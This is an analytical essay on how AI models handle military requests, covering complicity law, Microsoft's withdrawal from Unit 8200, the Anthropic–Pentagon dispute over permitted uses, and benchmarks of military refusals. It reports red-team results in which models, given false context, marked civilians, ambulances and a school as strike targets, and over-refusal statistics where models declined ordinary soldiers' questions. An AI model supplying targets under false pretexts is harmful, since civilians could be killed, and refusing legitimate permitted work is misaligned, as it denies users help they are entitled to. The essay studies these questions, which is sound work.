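| Launch times for tonight's lawful strike on an ammunition depot | Decline | Answer | Answer |
| A year's diesel order for a unit whose files show that it trucks prisoners to a quarry and shoots them | Answer | Decline | Probably answer |
| Next year's spare-parts forecast for drones that attack only military targets | Answer | Answer | Answer |
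| A leave roster for the office staff of a unit that tortures detainees | Answer | Usually answer | Answer |

The two approaches give opposite answers on the first two requests. Under the adapted test, the model should refuse to provide the launch times because they are part of an attack, but if help is judged by what the helper knows, it can provide them because the attack is lawful and there is no crime to assist. The adapted test allows the diesel order because the fuel is a bulk supply with many uses, while the knowledge approach requires refusal because the model has read that one of those uses is criminal. Almost anyone would want the model to refuse the diesel order, so the adapted test is the wrong one for that request.

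The last column shows why a developer shouldn't copy the Perišić rule. The rule protects defendants from decades in prison. Like the law's protections for civilians, it is much less needed when the only consequence is a refusal.

The leave roster is harder to judge. It keeps the unit running but probably has little effect on the torture. A shift plan for the guards in the interrogation block would help the torture more directly, as would a tidied list of detainees still to be questioned. A developer might reasonably choose to drop such a unit as a customer, but complicity law does not require it to refuse every piece of office work.

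Judging help by what the helper knows identifies wrongdoing much better than judging it by how close it is to the harm. But like any legality standard, it would require a model to find out whether the strike in the first row is lawful. If the model can't, judging by closeness at least identifies the requests where an undiscovered crime would kill people soonest.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spy agency, because of how the unit was using them. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit stored recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's system let officers play back and analyse millions of phone calls a day, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Storing such an archive is remote from any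 particular attack, so the adapted test would mostly have allowed it.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, citing its terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It did not say that anyone had used its products to choose targets or commit a war crime. Microsoft (2025) had reported in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza.

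Microsoft continued much of its work for Israel. Smith said the decision did not affect the company's work on the country's cyber security. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, lists software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, that it still provides to the defence ministry. The findings had not changed since September. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The decision may therefore have delayed the unit and cost it some money without ending the surveillance.

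The case shows that a company can refuse remote help for some uses and still keep the customer, but also that it is hard to learn how the help is being used. The May review involved an outside firm and interviews with dozens of employees, but missed the problem. For privacy reasons, the later review did not open the customer's files and relied on Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. Microsoft also cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers. Davies and Abraham add that senior people worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew.

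### How little a model knows

A model usually has less information than Microsoft's investigators had. It may see only one spreadsheet, with no colleagues to interview and no newspaper report about the account. Someone planning a massacre has good reason not to mention it when requesting diesel, and a rule based on knowledge would then not stop the model from helping. The rule could even give developers a reason not to investigate, since their staff would have to refuse less if they knew less. A court can infer knowledge, as the Hamburg court evidently did with Weinbacher, but only years later and with witnesses.

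Bechrakis (2026) argues in *Code of War* that aiding and abetting was not developed for decisions spread across designers, software and soldiers, and that courts should interpret knowledge and foreseeability with this in mind. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) also want judges to adapt accessory liability to AI systems that support military decisions. Such changes might give companies a stronger reason to investigate their customers, but they would not add any information to the model's conversation.

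The opposite danger is that a model told to avoid complicity starts to guess. Suppose it had handled Tesch's orders and seen only that a large camp was buying a lot of pesticide. Refusing would have been right if the camp was Auschwitz, but at an ordinary transit camp it could have left people exposed to typhus, which lice spread. The model's suspicion would also be uneven, because it knows most about the armies that journalists cover. It might refuse to write a canteen menu for a unit with bad press, yet plan the fuel supply for a unit that behaves worse but gets no coverage.

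A developer can limit both errors by asking less of the model. The model could decline when the conversation itself reveals the crime, as the quarry files do, and require less evidence when its output would help more. A request for detainees' home addresses deserves more suspicion than a request for a menu. The developer's staff would handle anything that depends on a pattern across months or on outside reporting, since they can question the customer and switch off particular services. They can do this only if someone at the company can see how the customer is using the model. Microsoft's privacy commitments largely ruled that out, and a military customer may refuse to allow it.

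## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute over permitted uses

A military customer may also reject a developer's limits. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance, so it could cut off part of Unit 8200's service. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded terms that would let it use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two of its bans, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Neither ban comes from the law on direct participation in hostilities.

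### From the contract to the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts that month, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

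That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each target. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI had made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen.

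Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

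On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He wrote that American soldiers would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech". The campaign against Iran, in which US forces reportedly used Claude, began the next day.

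### Two labels and two courts

Anthropic has since won one case and lost another, because the Pentagon applied the label under two laws. One, section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The other, section 4713, comes from a 2018 act on federal supply chain security. Anthropic (2026) stressed the difference in its brief to the appeals court in Washington.

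In California, Lin temporarily blocked the first label on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, had justified the label in a four-page memo by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin also noted that Michael was still negotiating with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and wrote "we are very close here".

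The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second label. The judges weighed one company's possible financial losses against the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the label by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude doing work the department considered authorised.

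Katsas's fear can be reconciled with Lin's findings. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it trains every new version and could train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon tests each version before using it. Those tests would probably catch a model that refused all targeting work, but they might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request still appears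 to be pending in early December. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing Trump's wider ban or barring contractors from all other business with Anthropic.

### What Anthropic forbids and what it allowed the Pentagon

Anthropic's usage policy bars ordinary customers from weapons work, including targeting and fire-control software. It also bars them from tracking people without consent, giving "battlefield management" as one example, and from interfering with military bases. Together, these clauses forbid most of what a model would decline under the adapted test.

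The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different terms with "certain governmental customers". The terms must suit the customer's public mission and legal powers, and Anthropic must judge that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's June 2024 policy contained the same clause.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were far looser than its published policy. By January 2026, according to Judge Lin, they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic then offered to drop every restriction except the two bans. This would presumably have allowed operational planning, target selection and partly autonomous weapons, such as a drone that steers itself to a target an officer has chosen, although Lin does not list these uses.

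Anthropic could not enforce even the two bans. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that Claude Gov gives them, and the scoring system cannot block anything. The bans were promises by the customer, so they would have done little to stop a unit that ignored them, unless Claude's training happened to make it refuse. They could still have mattered to military lawyers, who would have had to explain why the contract did not apply.

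### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Two of OpenAI's three red lines resemble Anthropic's, and the third forbids high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring. But the contract bars independently directed autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control, so the ban might narrow if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they change, though the published sentence on human control includes no date.

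OpenAI relies more on running its models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its signal, but less of an obstacle for a system in which a distant model chooses targets and sends their coordinates to missiles.

OpenAI strengthened its terms on surveillance on 2 March after public criticism. The new wording forbids the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had published only snippets of the contract. The government later released papers that include a section on "System Oversight", but it had blacked out the whole section.

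Those papers also allow OpenAI to send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Engineers who worked on particular strikes there could lose their protection from attack.

Google has disclosed less. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" clause for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI offered the Pentagon ordinary ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. Google later agreed to work on classified networks too. By September the government had not released that contract, and the Google papers that The Intercept obtained have no section on oversight.

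Until 2025 Google had a rule that was fairly close to the adapted test. It would not build technology whose main purpose was to cause or "directly facilitate injury to people". Like the legal tests, this rule depended on purpose and directness. It covered fewer kinds of harm, leaving out acts such as jamming an enemy radar, which injures nobody. It also required no nexus to war, so it applied in peacetime too.

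### The "minimal refusal rates" document

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, September 2026) quotes a passage from contract documents that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The passage describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's tasks included delivering, testing and refining these models.

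OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract leaves it out. The Pentagon also says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

There are some grounds for doubting that the document was only a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, took that back hours later, and eventually said it was not final. OpenAI and the government had also signed a separate paper on 6 February, which indicates that they agreed to a version with the same number, P00003. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. OpenAI may well be right, since a numbered version can go through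 several drafts, but outsiders cannot check without the final text. By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon did ask for a model that rarely refuses.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means little or no safeguards. It could also refer to adjustments that keep a model from refusing ordinary work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to adjust the service to suit the agency's work. An army would have similar trouble if a model refused to translate a repair manual because it mentioned rockets.

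A single refusal rate does not separate such mistakes from refusals that a developer intends. Ordinary ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A model following the adapted test would also decline if the strikes were part of an actual operation. A developer using that test could promise the Pentagon very few refusals on maintenance, pay and translation without promising the same about targeting.

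### How the terms compare with the three tests

The table compares the adapted test with Anthropic's last offer to the Pentagon and OpenAI's published terms. "Apparently" marks Anthropic positions inferred from the two bans it kept.

| Task for the Pentagon | Adapted test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a foreign army's long-term plans | Answer | Allowed | Allowed, but not for the intelligence agencies |
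| Finding and ranking targets for a planned strike | Decline | Apparently allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Working out the timing of that strike | Decline | Apparently allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Shutting down an enemy army's network | Decline | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Steering a drone to a target an officer chose | Decline | Apparently allowed | Allowed if lawful, but only from the cloud |
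| Choosing and attacking targets with no human decision | Decline | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Answer | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the ban on fully autonomous weapons clearly matches the adapted test. Such a weapon harms the enemy's forces, it is meant to help one side against the other, and the harm may follow from the model's output in one step. But Anthropic bans this use because it considers Claude not reliable enough, so it could lift the ban if later models were more reliable. The adapted test would require the model to refuse however reliable it became.

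The tests explain little in the rows above that ban. Anthropic and OpenAI treat an officer's final decision as what matters, whereas under the adapted test, the model's part in an attack matters regardless of who approves it.

Domestic surveillance fails the adapted test for the opposite reason. Collecting the phone records of millions of Americans harms no enemy operation and normally has nothing to do with an armed conflict between two parties, so it has no belligerent nexus. The reason to forbid it is the power it gives a government over its own citizens. The ACLU and CDT, two civil-liberties groups, supported Anthropic's challenge in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). A developer that relied only on the law of war would have no objection to such surveillance or to Unit 8200's archive of phone calls.

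Anthropic's rules also depend on who is asking. An unknown user who asks for help finding and destroying a rocket launcher violates the public policy, but a Pentagon analyst who made the same request apparently did not. The adapted test treats both users alike. Anthropic's approach has some merit, because a company can vet a customer and a model usually can't. But even when the user is the US military, a particular strike may be unlawful or the model may have identified the wrong building.

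### Elected governments and private suppliers

The government's argument is mainly about accountability. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's leadership. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. Khlaaf, who opposes much military use of AI, also worries that companies make decisions about warfare that are the duty of states.

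Michael's one good piece of evidence for this view was a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic seems to have meant the calls as a concession, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it sought any control beyond the usage restrictions. Still, commanders would not want to have to call a supplier for permission during a missile attack.

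However, a company doesn't normally have to sell a product for every purpose its customer wants. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin noted that nobody disputed its freedom to choose one. Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors also weakens his claim about a veto. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal delays it and may leave it with a worse model, but doesn't determine how it fights. The refusal would be closer to a veto if every capable developer adopted the same limits, or if the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. Hegseth's six-month transition suggests that replacing it was not easy.

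"Any lawful use" is also a less neutral standard than it sounds. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and the public may not learn their reasoning for years. Existing law may also have gaps, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Congress would be the right body to close them, but it can take years to act, and a supplier's ban in the meantime doesn't prevent Congress from legislating.

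The two principles conflict less if the developer settles its limits before the sale. The government then decides whether to carry out an operation, and the company decides which services to offer for it. The Pentagon can buy something else if it knows about a limit when it signs the contract, but a limit that depends on a phone call, or on a refusal that nobody expected, gives the company a say in the operation itself.

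### Whether a rule based on IHL would seem less ideological

A developer might try to answer Hegseth's complaint by replacing its own red lines with the adapted test. Its limits would then draw on a treaty negotiated by states and on the work of the ICRC, a neutral organisation, and they would apply to every army in every war. The Pentagon's manual uses the concept of direct participation, though it rejects parts of the ICRC's account. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a president would find it harder to attribute the adapted test to such a company.

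But the rule would not satisfy the Pentagon, which mainly demands access for every lawful purpose. Since international humanitarian law gives soldiers a right to participate directly in hostilities, Hegseth could fairly say that the company was using a test for whom the enemy may attack as a reason not to help American soldiers. The company would still have to defend its choice with other reasons, such as the danger of errors close to a strike.

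The adapted test would also restrict the Pentagon much more than Anthropic's two bans did, and at worse moments. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Under the adapted test, a model might help a unit for weeks with maps, spare parts and translations, then stop when the unit began to prepare an attack. A developer could reduce this danger by stating in the contract that the model is sold only for indirect work, so that no unit planned to rely on it for targeting, but many military customers would presumably buy from someone else.

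A model that refused only clear violations of IHL would fit an "any lawful use" contract better, because in principle it would refuse nothing the Pentagon is entitled to ask for. Anthropic and the Pentagon would still disagree about doubtful strikes, where the model would have to accept the officer's account or refuse her request with less information than she has.

Anthropic's argument about reliability is the least ideological in the dispute. The Pentagon can test how often Claude mistakes a farmer for a soldier, and both sides can revisit the question when models improve. The ban on mass surveillance rests on a judgement about what a government should be able to learn about its citizens, which no accuracy test can settle. Lin ruled that the government may not punish Anthropic for voicing such views, but the Pentagon remains free to choose a supplier that doesn't share them.

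## Which military requests models refuse when tested

Since 2025, researchers have tested in several ways what models do when someone asks them for a target, which a written ban or a contract does not show. Their results differ widely, partly because they disagree about when a model should refuse. GPT-5 Mini, for example, refused nearly every question in one test of military requests and none in another.

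### Vals AI's targeting tests

The test closest to the battlefield is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which the American evaluation company published on 17 November. It asked whether general models would do one part of a weapon system's work. The company tested 14 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, in these settings:

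- *Drone images.* Models marked targets in pictures from kamikaze, bomber and observation drones. Most of the pictures were artificial, and the researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics.
- *A long drone survey.* Models reported whether people were visible at one location after another. Simulated strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then saw pictures of the results. In one version, the models also chose where the drone went next.
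- *Satellite images.* Models marked and ranked targets in real pictures of Minab from before the American strike on the school there.

*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets straight away when the researchers asked directly. For the drone images, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 36%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 6%, according to *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026). Vals AI calls refusals uncommon, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's 6% unless Astra often answered without marking anything.

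In the satellite images, Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of trials. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a year earlier, did so in 6%, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026). These figures count any marked target, whether or not it was civilian. Anthropic's models became more willing to mark targets over roughly the same period in which the company made its written ban on targeting software more explicit. Anthropic said that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, while OpenAI said it was working on updates that would cover drones, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

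Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%, but any rate in that range is alarming. The result also counts against Albergotti's view that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab, although he meant software that compares images over time and searches public records. Three OpenAI models never marked the school when asked directly. This doesn't show that they recognised it as a school, because a model that declines the task also marks nothing.

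When asked to mark "military targets" or "military objectives" in the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. The wording may have made them more likely to mark something even when they should have marked nothing, but an officer in a hurry might word the request the same way.

Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models find targets, whether their answers comply with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in real US military work. According to EconoTimes, the company considers general models currently impractical for live targeting because they are slow and drones can carry only limited computing power. It is more worried that someone could use a model to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train a smaller targeting system on those labels.

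The adapted test handles that possibility badly. It would count marking a vehicle for a drone that is about to attack it as part of the attack, but would allow marking the same vehicle in old footage to train software for later use, because that is capacity-building. The picture and the answer could be identical in both cases. As with guidance software, a developer that wanted to stop the labelling of old footage would need a rule against weapons work at any stage.

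### Refusing the decision but supplying the target

Vals AI says models typically refuse to decide whether to strike, but it did not test this and gives no refusal rate. If it is right, models mostly refuse to make the final decision but often supply the information it depends on.

The models refuse to take the last causal step in an attack, but they don't refuse other tasks that are an integral part of one. Ordering a drone to fire comes close to satisfying the one-step rule. Drawing a box around a truck does not, but it counts as direct under the integral-part rule if it is part of a particular attack. Melzer meant the integral-part rule to cover acts like this, which the one-step rule misses.

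One likely reason is that a request to decide who dies is plainly about killing, while a request to mark vehicles resembles the image labelling that models do for farmers and insurers. Developers' published limits also focus on the final decision. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that an OpenAI model could still handle every step before the trigger is pulled.

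Whether a task counts as weapons work can depend on how much of the system is considered. Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* discusses a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the trial had to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker points out that whether it did depends on whether a tool that turns spoken commands into digital ones is judged alone or as part of the weapon. The integral-part rule requires looking at the whole operation, so a tool that passed on orders during an attack would count, like the radio operators in Melzer's example of a drone strike.

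Refusing only to make the decision may still have some value if a person then has to make it. But if the software that receives the marks makes the decision instead, the refusal achieves very little.

Some of the behaviour Vals AI criticises would be correct under the adapted test. A model should decline to find targets for a kamikaze drone in flight. The satellite task is less clear, because a list of military sites that nobody has yet planned to attack resembles a standing target database, which counts as indirect participation. Including a school on that list would be an error under any rule. The wider rule against giving out current military positions would cover both tasks.

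### Questions from veterans and questions from the rulebook

Other researchers count refusals as failures. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) assume that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and so benefits if general ones look unsuitable. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI, aiming for ones that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe.

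The researchers put these questions to 31 general models, which answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of them. The table shows a selection of the results. A few remaining responses said that the model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 0% |
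| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Think | 22.3% | 3.8% | 73.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% | 0.5% |

A deflection is a vague answer or a change of subject. FitzGerald and colleagues think the blank responses probably came from separate filters, so they are not refusals in the strict sense. This matters for Claude 4.5 Sonnet because such a filter may have stopped about one question in eight.

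The veterans chose questions that they expected to cause trouble, so models would refuse ordinary military work, such as a quartermaster's, far less often than these figures suggest. The company's interest doesn't seem to have distorted the scores in its favour. Its own EdgeRunner 20B, which it had trained for military tasks, answered only 3% of the questions, the same share as the OpenAI model it was built from. Military training alone evidently does not change what a model refuses.

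Small changes to a test can greatly change how often a model answers, so the ranking of models is more informative than any single percentage. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions without a reasoning step and 16.6% with one. FitzGerald and colleagues also had three models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Models that refused more of the originals generally refused more of the variations, but GPT 5.2 answered 15.9% of the variations, nearly four times its rate on the originals.

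*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals. Its benchmark, partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, has 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly limits it. The correct answer is the rule against excessive civilian harm, together with a duty to take feasible precautions.

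Most of the 21 models tested refused no questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, declining nine questions, or 1.7%. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as an error. They removed violent questions by hand so that refusals would not merely reflect filters triggered by certain words, but phrases such as "hostile intent" still seemed to cause a few refusals.

GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions but none of those in ARMOR 2025, where it answered about 94% correctly. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other general model, yet it was among the few that refused any in ARMOR 2025. The type of question evidently matters at least as much as the model. Choosing the correct rule from a list does little to help an army with an attack, so a model following the adapted test would also answer nearly all of ARMOR 2025.

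### Unlawful orders and simulated wars

*From Rogue to Safe AI*, a 2025 experiment, tested models on requests they should refuse because they would violate IHL. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the experiment used 322 prompts, including requests for advice on targeting civilians or using banned weapons, and showed that leading models can recognise and reject openly unlawful requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals most often, 80% of the time, while some other models refused curtly without explanation. Explanations have some value beyond the refusal itself, because a soldier who learns which rule an order would break can raise it with a lawyer.

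Few people who use a model to plan an unlawful attack will say that it is unlawful. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) therefore tests what models recommend when the legal problem is part of the situation. The benchmark ran nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and it reports refusals separately from legal compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios and complied with the law in 92% of its legal choices. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often, at 18.4%, and complied slightly less, at 88.5%. Three small models that can run on a laptop almost never refused, but complied less than 40% of the time.

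Across all nine models, those that refused more also tended to comply more, probably because the larger models do better at both. Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal and compliance are "completely decoupled" is therefore too strong, but their evidence does show that a refusal rate is a poor substitute for checking what a model recommends.

Refusals also differed by region. The leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Li and colleagues had removed country names, so the models presumably recognised the conflict from other details. The researchers attribute the difference to training on politically sensitive subjects. Neither the legality of an attack nor closeness to it would justify treating the two regions differently.

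*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the October 2025 study, measured which actions models chose rather than how often they refused. In 90 simulated crises, copies of one model played six countries and chose from a list of actions that included strikes on military sites, railways and hospitals. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. These models are old by now, so the results provide little evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because a model that refuses a direct request to bomb a hospital may later choose that strike from a list, which a refusal test would miss.

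### What each test counts as a mistake

| Test | What models had to do | What counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Find people and targets in pictures | Helping, especially if the target is civilian |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answer questions likely to be refused | Not answering |
| Johns and colleagues | Pick the correct rule | Refusing or picking wrongly |
| *From Rogue to Safe AI* | Respond to requests for violations of IHL | Helping |
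| Li and colleagues | Recommend a course of action | Recommending a violation |
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* | Choose actions in a crisis | Striking a civilian target |

A model that refused everything would meet Vals AI's standard perfectly but score zero on the veterans' questions. Neither result would help a developer that wants its model to forecast demand for tyres but refuse to find targets. Anthropic's September tests don't help either, because they measured how well models do such work, not when they refuse it.

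None of these tests ranks requests by how close they are to harm. FitzGerald and colleagues came closest by having a model write a further set of questions in 62 categories, such as geospatial intelligence and drone swarm coordination. But the categories are subjects, so a question about geospatial intelligence could concern the history of aerial mapping or the position of a launcher that a battery is about to shell.

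Johns and colleagues want "calibrated refusals", meaning refusals that distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones. A model that refused this way could still help with every stage of a lawful strike.

Researchers could test whether refusals depend on how closely a task is linked to an attack by writing pairs of requests that differ only in that link. For example, they could ask a model to translate a rocket launcher's manual for a training school, and then for a team about to attack that launcher. They would then compare the refusal rates for the two versions. A model that refused both 60% of the time would be reacting to the subject, which its overall refusal rate would not show. The test should also include requests to map schools and hospitals near a target, since refusing these would be a mistake even when they are closely linked to an attack.

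### What a model can know about a request

Even a model trained on such pairs could apply the adapted test only to the information it receives. This is usually the user's messages and files, any standing instructions from the business that runs the service, and sometimes the results of the model's own searches. The business might state in those instructions that the users are a brigade's supply staff, and the model generally has no independent way to check this.

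This affects the harm element least, because a picture of a rocket launcher shows what harm is possible. Identity and purpose are harder to judge, as the photo of the launcher beside the church showed. Even a developer that has vetted the customer knows only who holds the account, not why someone asked a particular question.

Belligerent nexus depends most on these facts. In the Vals tests, most of the refusals disappeared when testers gave the models false context about the task. A model that relies on the user's explanation to decide nexus will therefore refuse mainly when users are honest or careless.

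The legal test offers a partial remedy, because it relies mostly on circumstances rather than a person's private intentions. A developer could similarly train its model to consider what could happen if it answered and the user's explanation were false. A false explanation matters little when the user wants a novel summarised, but people could die if the user wants the people in apparently live drone footage located, so an unsupported explanation shouldn't be enough for that request. This approach would sometimes turn away a mountain-rescue team, so the developer would need a way to approve such users in advance. It also wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a soldier can observe the circumstances of an act, whereas a model relies mostly on information the user supplies.

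A deadline, a named unit or a live video feed may suggest a specific operation and so help the model judge causation, but an officer who asks for a route or a translation has little reason to mention a secret attack. The model will then tend to answer requests that it would decline if it knew the full context. Its mistakes about nexus will mostly lead to the same result. Since the adapted test calls for refusal only when every element is met, missing information usually makes the model more likely to help.

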